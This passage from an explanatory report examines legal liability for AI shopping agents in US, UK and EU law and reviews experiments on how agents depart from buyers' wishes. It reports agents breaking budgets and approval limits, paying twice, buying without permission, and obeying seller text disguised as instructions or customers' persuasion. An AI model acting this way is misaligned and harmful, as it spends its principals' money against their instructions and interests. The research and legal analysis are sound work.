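Some wallet companies may have duties under Regulation E. The regulation's definition of a financial institution includes a company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. A wallet that only passes on an existing card might fall outside this definition. A company that gave users its own means of paying from their bank accounts would have a harder time arguing that only the bank had duties to them.

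Agents could also bypass cards. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for low fees will pay through new systems that use stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value. These systems may have no chargebacks or zero-liability promises, and it is unclear how far Regulation E covers payments in cryptocurrency. The association has an interest in this warning because its members earn fees from cards, but the loss of protection is a real concern. An agent that saved the buyer 2% on forty chairs by paying this way could leave her unable to dispute the purchase.

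### Banks, consumer advocates and regulators

Banks expect customers to complain to them first, whoever caused the mistake. Two industry leaders told a banking conference in June 2026 that banks had not designed their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). The Consumer Bankers Association nonetheless thinks immediate changes to the law are unlikely and perhaps unnecessary. It suggests private rules, like those of the card networks, that would bind AI developers and merchants as well as banks. Such rules could place losses on providers, but each company writing them would prefer that someone else bear the losses.

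Its paper came out of a two-day meeting in late 2025 that included the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America. Because the meeting's rules protected speakers' identities, the paper does not attribute any position to either group. Only a small minority of participants wanted new legislation. One person proposed that states license AI providers and require them to post bonds to cover consumers' losses. If a provider went bankrupt, its bond could cover a loss such as the forty unwanted chairs. Another proposal was to ban kickbacks from merchants, as US law already does for referrals in home sales. This was one of the few ideas that would directly address a deviation like the $295 chair.

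Most advice to consumers is about limiting losses. Aaron Painter, who runs an identity-verification company, told Kiplinger that banks treat a purchase by an AI agent as the customer's responsibility, which he called "the new refund trap". He recommends giving the agent a separate account with a small balance. Such an account would have stopped the purchase of forty chairs more reliably than anything in Regulation E, if it did not allow overdrafts.

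Federal banking agencies excluded AI agents from their guidance in 2026, while state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). New York's acting financial superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said in June that she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows (Pizzolato, 2026, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*). In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents were unfair.

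At a payments industry conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney made the clearest proposal, that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). This would work well for the egg purchase, because OpenAI controlled the confirmation step that failed, and neither Instacart nor the card company could have fixed it. It would also cover the forty chairs if the buyer could prove that she asked for one. If her request had been vaguer, the provider could fairly say that its software had followed it. The proposal would not change the outcome for the buyer of the $295 chair, because her agent did not exceed its instructions.

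### Payments in the UK and the EU

Liability under British and European law also depends first on whether the payer consented to the payment. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may owe up to £35 or €50 if someone misused a lost or stolen card, and the whole amount if the payer was grossly negligent with the security details. A bank might argue that giving those details to an agent was grossly negligent. Customers must also authenticate the amount and payee for many online payments, so the buyer would often see the bill for forty chairs before any money moved. A customer who authorised a seller to take a payment without specifying the exact amount can sometimes reclaim it if it was larger than they could reasonably have expected. UK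 credit card companies also share the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on many purchases above £100 and up to £30,000, but a dealer that delivers the forty chairs an agent ordered has neither misrepresented them nor broken the contract.

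## Terms of service and claims against the agent's provider

A buyer who gets no refund from the seller or the bank can turn to the company that supplied the agent, which often had the best chance to prevent the mistake. But its terms of service usually limit what it will pay, and may make the customer responsible for everything the agent does. European law overrides more of these terms than American law does. Even in Europe, the buyer needs a legal claim that covers purely financial loss, and some of the most obvious claims do not.

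### Ordering through an agent at Target

Some sellers have written their own rules for AI agents. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) let an agent use a customer's account at the US retail chain only if both the customer and Target have approved it. Anything the agent does within the customer's permissions counts as the customer's act. The customer must review the agent's activity and promptly report anything outside those permissions. The *Provision record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, shows that the duty to review was still in place in August.

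An agent may disobey an instruction while staying within its permissions. Suppose the buyer lets an agent sign in and place orders, and then asks it for one chair. An agent that orders forty has disobeyed her but has arguably stayed within its permission to place orders. If she had also approved a limit of $300 per order, she could show that the agent exceeded it.

Her position is less certain because another sentence in the terms treats purchases by an agent "that you have authorized" as authorised, which could cover every purchase by an approved agent, whatever its limits. American courts often read an ambiguous standard term against the company that wrote it. Target also promises to consider the permissions in force, the evidence of authorisation and the applicable law when it evaluates a dispute. A buyer therefore has a fair argument if she set a limit and a poor one if she did not.

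Target accepts no responsibility for the agent's conduct and does not guarantee that the agent will do what the customer intends. It excludes all liability for direct or indirect losses from using its site, and says a dissatisfied customer's only remedy is to stop using the site. For New Jersey residents, the exclusion does not cover losses from Target's own negligence, fraud, recklessness or intentional misconduct.

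A customer with a complaint must first send a signed letter by certified mail and negotiate for 60 days. She can then take her claim to small claims court or to JAMS, a private arbitration company, but only as an individual. If the same lawyers bring 25 or more similar claims, at most 50 go first and the rest wait.

A customer who uses an agent that Target hasn't approved is worse off, because using it breaks Target's terms. Shops differ on which agents they accept. *Walmart welcomes external AI agents* (James, 2026) reports that Walmart began admitting outside agents in October 2026 under new agent terms, while *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes retailers that are still deciding how, or whether, to let agents in. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over a shopping agent that used customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but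 not Amazon's. That lawsuit is about access to the shop, so it will not settle what a provider owes a customer whose agent bought the wrong thing.

### What the providers agree to pay

Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for "all Actions", which include anything its services do on the user's behalf. The wording has no exception for actions the user did not ask for. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Anthropic limits its total liability to $100 or what the customer paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. ConductAtlas also quotes OpenAI's limit, which is $100 or the previous twelve months' payments.

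| Company | Who answers for the agent's orders | The most it will pay | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The customer, within the permissions given | Nothing, outside New Jersey | Individual arbitration or small claims court |
| OpenAI | The customer, who must approve each wallet purchase | The greater of $100 and 12 months' payments | Individual arbitration or small claims court, unless the customer opted out early |
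| Anthropic | The customer, for all actions | The greater of $100 and six months' payments | California courts |

The last column gives the two AI companies' rules for American consumers as they stood in 2025.

For someone who pays $20 a month, the limit is $240 at OpenAI and $120 at Anthropic. The buyer who lost $3,900 on the forty chairs could therefore recover at most about 6% of her loss from OpenAI or 3% from Anthropic. A user of a free service could recover at most $100.

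OpenAI also excludes liability for indirect and consequential losses, which are often larger than the direct ones. Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who has a conference in Paris, Texas. Even if she can cancel the bookings, she may miss the conference or pay more for a late hotel room in Texas, and the exclusion is meant to cover losses of that kind.

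The customer may also have trouble identifying which company to claim against. OpenAI's *Service terms* distinguish the agents that OpenAI builds from those that other businesses build and offer through ChatGPT. A business that builds a shopping agent on another company's model has its own contract with that company. Stern and Greenwood found that many model suppliers' terms make the business cover the supplier's losses, sometimes without limit, and promise nothing in return. A small shopping service may therefore be unable to recover its customers' refunds from the company whose model made the mistake.

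### What a disobedient human agent would owe

If the buyer had hired a person to shop for her, American agency law would give her much better claims. An agent must obey the principal's lawful instructions and stay within the authority given. If a human shopper ordered forty chairs instead of one, and the dealer could hold the buyer to the order because the shopper had apparent authority, the shopper would owe her the $3,900.

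An agent must also take as much care as agents normally do in similar circumstances, and Desai and Riedl note that the standard is higher for an agent with special skills. The buyer of the $295 chair could rely on this duty if a competent shopper would have found the $240 one. She would have to show that the cheaper chair was just as good and not hard to find.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) writes that the duty of loyalty forbids agents from profiting from the principal's transactions, supporting the other side, competing with the principal, or using the principal's property or confidential information for other purposes. Agents must also tell their principals about important facts, including their own breaches, and the agent bears the burden of proving that it disclosed enough.

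Suppose the shopper chose the $295 chair because the seller paid a secret commission of 5%, or $14.75. The buyer could claim the commission without proving any loss, because an agent may not keep such a profit. If a loyal shopper would have bought the cheaper chair, the buyer could also claim the $55, for a total of $69.75. The shopper might also have to give up any fee and, in a bad case, pay punitive damages.

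### Whether the provider can be the legal agent

The company that runs the software might owe these duties if a court treated that company as the customer's legal agent, though the software itself cannot. According to Stern and Greenwood, the court would consider how the customer set up the software, what terms she accepted and what the provider told sellers about its authority.

Providers can try to avoid this result through their terms. Stern and Greenwood describe three positions a provider might take. It can accept that it is the customer's agent, call itself an independent contractor, or maintain that the customer performs every action and the provider only supplies access and infrastructure. Some companies already accept agency in their terms, perhaps to win customers' trust and because a principal must reimburse an agent for the costs of authorised acts. A provider could also pay another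 firm to be the customer's agent, much as some online shops use a separate company that is legally the seller.

Under the Restatement, agency arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, and the contract's label for the relationship is not conclusive. A shopping provider seems to do much of this, since it receives the customer's request, runs the software on its own computers, and may send the order and the payment. If a buying service had an employee who typed customers' requests into the same software, few people would doubt that the service was the customers' agent. It would be strange if the service no longer owed them an agent's duties once they typed the requests themselves.

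Investment advice offers a partial precedent. Since at least 2017, the US securities regulator has treated automated advisers as owing clients the same duties as human advisers. Those duties come from a statute that covers anyone in the business of giving investment advice, and there is no such statute for shopping.

Advertising may help the customer too. Scholz (2021) describes American cases about personal data in which courts held companies to duties that were not in their contracts, because the companies had reassured consumers in privacy policies and other statements. A customer could make a similar argument about purchases if a provider advertised that its assistant "always shops in your interest".

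The main argument against treating the provider as the user's agent is that the provider never agreed to be one. A company with millions of users offers each of them the same service, and nobody there knows that a particular customer wants a chair. She controls what the software does for her but cannot give orders to the company. On this view, the provider is like the maker of a spreadsheet program, who is not the agent of everyone who uses it to prepare a budget. DeMott's view that AI agents are their users' instruments supports the same conclusion.

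The duty of loyalty is a further obstacle to treating the provider as the customer's agent. DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that agency always brings fiduciary duties, so a court that held a provider to its customer's instructions as an agent could not excuse it entirely from loyalty. A company that earns commissions from sellers would have to disclose them and get the customer's consent, or stop taking them. Courts may hesitate to impose this on a whole industry when deciding a dispute over a single purchase.

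Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents because software cannot consent to a relationship and does not fear having to pay. These are good reasons not to treat the software as an agent, but weak reasons not to treat the company that provides it as one, since a company can both consent and pay. Desai and Riedl would instead use agency law as a list of goals for engineers, and they point out that the usual methods of training AI systems leave out loyalty. Kolt does not apply agency law directly either. He would assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it, which often means the provider.

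The customer's case against the provider is strongest when the provider picks the seller, places the order and handles the payment, and weakest when she runs a general-purpose model in her own browser and gives it her passwords. No court appears to have decided the question for a shopping agent in a published judgment.

If a court did find agency, it would need a way to tell whether the software had been loyal. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) proposes a legal framework for testing loyalty through the agent's observable behaviour. The buyer of the $295 chair sees only her own purchase, so a test that showed an agent repeatedly choosing partners' goods over better ones would be useful evidence for her.

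### Breach of contract and negligence

A claim for breach of contract requires a broken promise, and American providers promise little. Their terms typically offer the service "as is", which removes most of the guarantees the law would otherwise imply. A specific statement, such as "never spends more than you allow", is harder to disclaim, but the buyer must show that it became part of the contract.

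British consumers are better protected. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and their terms cannot exclude that duty. If an agent ordered forty chairs for someone who had clearly asked for one, the order would be strong evidence of a breach, unless the provider could show that it had tested and supervised the software properly. The purchase of the $295 chair would be weak evidence, because careful shoppers also miss bargains.

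A negligence claim does not depend on a promise, but courts in the United States and England generally refuse compensation for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury or property damage. One reason is that a single careless act can cost many people money. Another is that people who already have a contract can use it to allocate such losses. The losses in both chair purchases are purely financial.

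The rule has exceptions, including one for reasonable reliance on false information, which is how Jake Moffatt recovered his loss from Air Canada. If a shopping assistant falsely told its user that the $295 chair was the cheapest of its kind, and she approved the purchase for that reason, she could make a similar claim. If the agent bought the chair without telling her anything, she would have no statement to rely on.

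English law also allows the claim when a company has assumed responsibility for someone's financial affairs. In *Henderson v Merrett Syndicates* (1994), investors in the Lloyd's insurance market could sue the agents who had managed their underwriting carelessly, even though some also had contracts with those agents. A shopping provider that takes charge of a customer's purchases looks a little like a managing agent, but it would answer that its terms expressly disclaim that responsibility.

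The buyer would still have to prove carelessness. Kolt suggests that the law might expect more from an agent built for a particular field than from a general-purpose one, as it does from human specialists. He warns that this could lead large AI companies to avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller firms with less money to spend on safety.

### Product liability

Product liability lets people recover for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. American courts have begun to apply it to AI software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed after a teenager's death. But under American product liability's own version of the rule on financial loss, a buyer must normally rely on the contract if the product only worked badly and cost her money.

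The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and removes several problems of proof that a claimant would face in negligence. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms.

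None of this helps either chair buyer, because the directive covers only some kinds of loss:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally

A manufacturer could be liable if its agent deleted a family's photographs while tidying a computer, but not if the agent spent $11,200 on chairs, because the chairs are undamaged and the buyer has lost only money. National law can still allow other claims for that loss, such as breach of contract. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

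### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not plead that the system caused the harm autonomously. This prevents providers from arguing that nobody should be liable for a decision the software made by itself. Kolt warns that the companies involved could point to an agent's autonomy to escape responsibility.

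AB 316 leaves other defences available. A provider can still dispute that its software caused the loss, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else, including a customer whose request was vague. The statute also creates no new claim, so the buyer of the forty chairs would still have to prove a breach of contract, negligence or some other wrong. It does not change the provider's limit on damages.

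The statute may matter most when a provider's engineers cannot explain what happened. It prevents the provider from presenting the order for forty chairs as the software's own unpredictable choice. The provider has to argue about foreseeability instead, and wrong quantities are among the most foreseeable mistakes a shopping agent can make.

AB 316 also covers people who use AI, so it could work against the buyer. If the dealer sued her for refusing the forty chairs, she could not defend herself by arguing that her agent had acted autonomously. She could still argue that the dealer should have known of the mistake, because that defence does not depend on the agent's autonomy.

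### Terms a court could refuse to enforce

American courts usually enforce limits on liability for ordinary mistakes, even when the customer never read the terms. But they can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which generally means one that is extremely one-sided and that the customer had no real choice about accepting. A court might enforce a $100 limit on a free service. It is more likely to reject Target's exclusion of every loss, and Target's separate rule for New Jersey suggests that its lawyers saw a risk there.

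A limit on liability may not protect a dishonest provider. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code prevents companies from using a contract to escape liability for their own fraud or wilful injury. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that this applies to clauses that limit damages for wilful wrongs as well as clauses that exclude them. So a provider whose agent misread "one" as "forty" could probably rely on its limit, but a provider that promised neutral advice while secretly taking sellers' money might not be able to.

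Terms that ban group lawsuits are harder to challenge, because the US Federal Arbitration Act generally protects them. They matter a great deal for small losses, since few lawyers would take a case worth $55 to one client. No term can remove UETA's right to cancel where it applies, but that right is against the seller, not the provider.

Courts in Britain and the EU have more power over consumer contracts. A term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in rights and obligations against them. A clause that made users responsible for every action of an agent, including actions they had forbidden, could well fail this test. In Britain, a term that requires arbitration of a consumer's claim for £5,000 or less is automatically unfair. A provider also cannot cap its liability for careless service below the price the customer paid, and a higher cap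 must still be fair.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* have a separate version for people in the United Kingdom who use the service wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession. Organisations get commercial terms instead. A British firm that ordered forty chairs by mistake would therefore have much less protection than a consumer who made the same mistake, although a court could still consider whether some exclusions in the standard commercial terms were reasonable.

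### Regulators

Britain's CMA gives the most direct official guidance on responsibility, comparing AI agents to employees. The guidance is aimed at firms that use agents to deal with consumers, such as a shop whose agent handles refunds. A company that sells a shopping agent to the public also deals with consumers, so the same law covers what it tells them. If the company hid that sellers' payments influenced the agent's choices, the CMA could treat this as misleading.

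The CMA can decide without going to court that a company has broken consumer law, order it to pay compensation, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. That is a more serious threat to a provider than a claim over one purchase, such as a chair. But the guidance does not require a provider to refund every unwanted purchase, and an honest mistake by a properly tested agent may not break consumer law.

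Stern and Greenwood expect that state attorneys general in the United States might investigate a provider for unfair or deceptive conduct if its agents made frequent or serious mistakes. Regulators have used such powers against older ordering services. In 2024, the food delivery company Grubhub agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that included misleading customers about delivery costs. A provider could face a similar case if it advertised that its agent followed instructions while knowing that the agent often ignored spending limits.

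### Recovering $55

The liability limits do not affect the buyer of the $295 chair, because she lost $55 and even a free user can claim up to $100. Her difficulty is proving that the $240 chair was equally good and available at the time, and that the provider did something wrong. The agent kept to her $300 limit, so she cannot claim that it disobeyed her. Without the provider's records, she cannot tell whether the agent overlooked the cheaper chair or had a reason to avoid it.

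Suppose she goes to small claims court in California, where filing a claim of this size costs $30. If she wins, she gets her $55 and normally the fee back. If she doesn't, she loses the $30. She would need a better than 35% chance of winning to break even on average, before counting her time. With no evidence except the two prices, her chance is probably much lower.

If she could prove a secret commission and a court treated the provider as her agent, she could claim the $69.75 that a disloyal human shopper would owe. With the same proof, she might recover more under state consumer law. In New York, a court can award up to three times the loss, or $165 here, for wilful deception and can order the provider to pay her lawyer's fees. But she would probably learn of the commission only through a regulator, a journalist or an employee.

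So she can realistically expect nothing from the provider, or perhaps a small credit if she complains and the company wants to keep her as a customer. She would do better to send the chair back, if the seller accepts returns.

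## Experiments on how AI agents depart from what buyers want

The buyer of the $295 chair would struggle to prove a claim because she does not know which chairs her agent passed over, or why. Researchers who build simulated shops have this information because they set the prices and write the agents' instructions. In their tests, the best current models almost never break a stated budget or pay the same bill twice. Poor choices within the budget have been harder to eliminate, and researchers have tested the newest models for them less often.

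### Budgets and repeat payments

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents haggle over cars, electronics and homes. Each buyer's agent was told to get the lowest price within a budget. The researchers tested nine models on 50 products at five budget levels, some of them too low for any sensible sale. Agents using the worst model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B, accepted a price above the budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. All these breaches happened when the budget was below the list price. When budgets were generous, some agents told the seller how much they could spend and then agreed to pay more than the list price.

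Those models are now old, and newer ones almost never exceed a stated limit. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave sixteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a shopper's history, a product and a maximum price. When an otherwise suitable product cost 20% more than the maximum, the models bought it in 0.4% of cases.

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested current models with very small amounts of real money. Agents with digital wallets bought financial data from simulated sellers, often for a cent or less. The client wanted correct answers and an accurate expense report, without the agent exceeding the budget or paying more than the listed prices. Some sellers quoted more than the listed price or asked the agent to pay again for data it had already bought. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra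 each failed only one of the 80 tasks, and none made a payment or budget error. Weaker models did much worse, with GPT-6 Luna passing only 36 tasks. Across all twelve models, agents paid again in 52 of the 108 cases in which a seller asked them to.

Failing a task did not always cost the client more than passing it. In one task, a seller asked both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 to pay again for the same company filing. Sonnet paid another tenth of a cent and failed. Opus refused, bought the filing elsewhere for one cent and passed, which cost the client nine-tenths of a cent more. Most clients would still want an agent that refuses, because paying twice for a larger purchase would be expensive. Each model attempted each task only once, and the company behind the benchmark also operates the gateway through which the models ran.

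Agents do worse when they have to obtain permission during the task. *Bank-World* (2026) tested agents on banking work in which they had to get approval for a specific payment and amount before making it. On nine tasks, models from three companies broke this rule in 41 of the 188 attempts in which they made a payment, while xAI's Grok never broke it in 67. In one attempt, a Gemini agent read that a revised request was still pending, then transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650. Some violations were less serious, such as five payments that were $20.47 below the approved amount.

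A budget also protects the user only if the agent can find the full price. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that read a resort's entire rate page and still could not tell whether a three-night stay fit the budget. If it had booked and overspent, the page would have been partly to blame.

### Page position and sales talk

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They told the agent to choose a good product for a typical person, so there was no real customer whose wishes it could get wrong. In some tests, however, one answer was clearly best. When seven listings were identical and the eighth was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to pick the cheaper one in 25.8% of trials and the newer GPT-4.1 in 9.3%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed even a 10% discount in 32.5% of trials, while Claude Sonnet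 4 always found it. The smallest errors would cost a buyer little, such as $2.40 for missing a 1% discount on a $240 chair.

Position on the page had a larger effect. The researchers shuffled the products, varied their prices and ratings at random, and estimated how much each feature contributed to a product's score with each model. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to the score, while price lowered it by 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price. Moving a product to the top row would therefore offset multiplying its price by about 2.13 (e^(1.224/1.623)).

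A chair in the top row could cost more than twice as much as the same chair in the bottom row and be just as likely to sell. The price increase that offset the advantage of the top row was 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest figures are extrapolations, because most price changes in the experiment were smaller than about 35%. Telling the agents to ignore position only slightly reduced the effect.

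Labels also affected which products agents chose. An "Overall Pick" badge offset a price increase of 65% to 138%, depending on the model, even though the researchers had assigned it at random. On a real site, the badge might be useful evidence of quality. A "Sponsored" tag made agents slightly less likely to choose a product.

Sellers can also change their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues asked a second AI model to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference to the product's share of purchases, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 percentage points.

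*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how much one added sentence in a product's description offsets a higher price. Seven AI models chose between two headphones or two coffee machines that matched except for a line such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." The researchers then raised the price of the product with the extra line until the model chose it only half the time. For six of these lines, the models chose the product with the line at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

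A premium of 21.4% would raise the price of a $240 chair to $291, which is within the buyer's $300 limit and close to what she paid. The extra $51 would not necessarily be a loss, because a true statement about a product's popularity gives a shopper some information. If the statement was false or irrelevant to her, she got nothing for the extra money. Most of the models in this study were older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the premiums may differ for current ones.

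### Purchases that people wanted to approve

A principal may want to see a product before an agent buys it, even if it is within budget. Shimizu and colleagues created shopper profiles from real review histories and asked fifteen people to play those shoppers. For each of 270 cases, the participants chose whether the agent should leave the product alone, ask first or buy it automatically. Even when the product suited the shopper, the price was normal and returns were allowed, participants rejected an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers.

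The models were much more willing to buy. They went ahead in 39% to 87% of the cases in which the person playing the shopper would not have allowed it, and GPT-5.5 did so in 51%. This is partly because their instructions favoured buying, as they were told that the user had delegated the purchase and did not want unnecessary questions. The people playing the shopper also often disagreed with each other, and two of them co-wrote the study.

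When the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste, the agents still bought it 89% of the time. They also bought products when the listing had missing or contradictory information about something the shopper cared about, such as the fit of a shoe. In 60% of those purchases, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting.

Adding written rules to the agent's instructions cut GPT-5.5's rate of unwanted purchases from 51% to 17%. The researchers derived each person's rules from that person's answers. One such rule was to check with the person before buying anything nonreturnable. The improvement would probably be smaller in new situations, because the researchers tested the agents on the same cases they had used to derive the rules.

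### The first acceptable offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market at Microsoft in which agents for fictional customers exchanged messages with agents for fictional restaurants and building contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities at the lowest price, and the researchers valued a complete match at twice the average price of the items. If a meal cost $10 on average, the right meal was worth $20, so the customer gained $12 by buying it for $8 and $8 by buying it for $12. An $8 meal at a restaurant without the required parking was worth nothing, so the customer lost $8.

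Agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, and rarely chose the third. In some tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. Accepting the first offer costs the buyer nothing when the offers are equally good, but it can be expensive when a better one arrives later.

More choice also made the results worse. When agents saw 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. It fell by 44% with GPT-5, although the researchers had set that model to do very little reasoning. The agents did much better when the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then came close to the best possible result, so the search caused much of the problem.

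*PriceBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for booking agents, first tests whether the order of the options affects a model's choices. If a model mostly picks the first option, its choices reveal little about how it weighs price against quality.

### Giving way to persuasion

Some businesses in the Microsoft market used false credentials, fake reviews or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. These tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the disguised text often redirected all payments to the dishonest business.

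Persistent people were harder for agents to resist than misleading text. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the office shop run by Claude. In the first phase, customers had talked Claude into selling at a loss, and Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. For the second phase, the company used newer models, showed the agent what each item had cost, and told it to check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Weeks with losses became rare, but because these changes were made together, the newer models may explain only part of the improvement.

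Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. Anthropic thinks the problem came partly from training the models to be helpful, which led them to act more like friends than shopkeepers.

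Journalists at the Wall Street Journal later tested a version of the shop and found ways to get free goods. *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, puts the losses in the trials at more than $1,000.

### When both sides use agents

The side with the weaker agent usually gets the worse deal. Zhu and colleagues compared negotiations between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with negotiations in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents earned 7% to 14% less.

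The difference between buyers and sellers probably comes from the list price, which both sides could see. Two strong agents settled on average about 6% below it, so a weak buyer who got no discount would lose only about that much. A weak seller could lose more, because the price could drop well beyond that 6%. The sums are also a poor guide to everyday shopping, because the average payment was more than $1.4 million and so mostly reflects home prices.

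In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude which of their belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy, and each got $100 to spend. Their agents haggled over Slack without asking anyone to approve a deal. In the market whose deals were honored, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran three other markets at the same time for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

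For the same item, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a buyer with the weaker agent overpaid by roughly 12%. That is much more than the 2% in the earlier study, perhaps because used goods have no list price to limit the haggling. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

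The employees did not notice, and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people represented by a different model in each mixed market, 11 preferred the deals Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to its prices. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, and the deals that involved Haiku were simulated.

Newer models show similar gaps. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, GPT-5.2 earned $931 selling to GPT-5-mini. When the two switched roles, GPT-5-mini earned $680 as the seller. Because both roles changed, the $251 difference combines better selling with weaker buying.

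Two good agents can also miss a deal that would be better for both sides. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) scored bargaining by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is the most that buyer and seller could gain together.

### What the seller and the buyer can see

Many of these deviations look different to the buyer and the seller. The table shows whether an outsider would notice a deviation, where the outsider is the other party to the sale.

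| Deviation | Obvious or plausible | Could the principal notice it from the receipt alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying one seller twice for the same thing | Obvious | Yes, if the receipt lists both payments |
| Paying more than the seller's list price | Obvious | Only if the principal knows the list price |
| Breaking a budget | Plausible, unless the seller knows the budget | Yes |
| Selling far below cost | Obvious, if the customer knows what the goods are worth | Yes, if the shop's owner knows the cost |
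| Choosing the dearer of two equal products because of its position or label | Plausible | No |
| Taking the first offer when a later one is better | Plausible | No |
| Buying without enough information about the product | Plausible | No, though the principal may find out on using it |
| Getting a worse price because the other side has a stronger agent | Plausible | No |

When an agent exceeds its budget, the buyer can easily tell, but the seller usually can't because it doesn't know the limit. Similarly, in Project Deal, an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He could recognise the mistake from the item's name, but the seller's agent had no reason to question the sale.

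Receipts lack the information needed to detect the other plausible deviations. Chen and colleagues asked agents to find a cryptocurrency investment that met certain requirements. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each bought three web searches and spent the full budget of three cents. Sol's answer scored 100 out of 100, while Luna reported that no suitable investment existed and scored zero, a difference that a client could not have seen from the payments alone.

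A signed mandate would not fill this gap either. *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that current payment protocols sign the transaction but not the decision behind it. The buyer of the $295 chair would need a record of the alternatives her agent saw and their prices at the time.

### Stronger and newer models

The early findings about broken budgets and missed discounts largely no longer hold for newer models. Models can improve quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 made payment or budget errors in 5% of Chen and colleagues' payment tasks, and Fable 5.2 made none. Even the best models were less reliable at the research they bought the data for. Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 74 out of 100, but fully passed only 43 of 76 questions.

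Good results do not require the most expensive model. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $1.43 per payment task, mostly for computing, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.26 and made no payment or budget errors. GPT-6 Luna cost $0.07 but made such errors in almost a third of the tasks. A company still has a reason to use Luna, because it is cheaper, if customers pay for the mistakes.

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tested agents that set prices for sellers. For three of four companies, the newest model did worse at its default settings than an earlier one. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.100, compared with 0.295 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.100 to 0.307 with more reasoning. GPT-5.4, also given more reasoning, lost fewer sales but gave up more money by charging too little.

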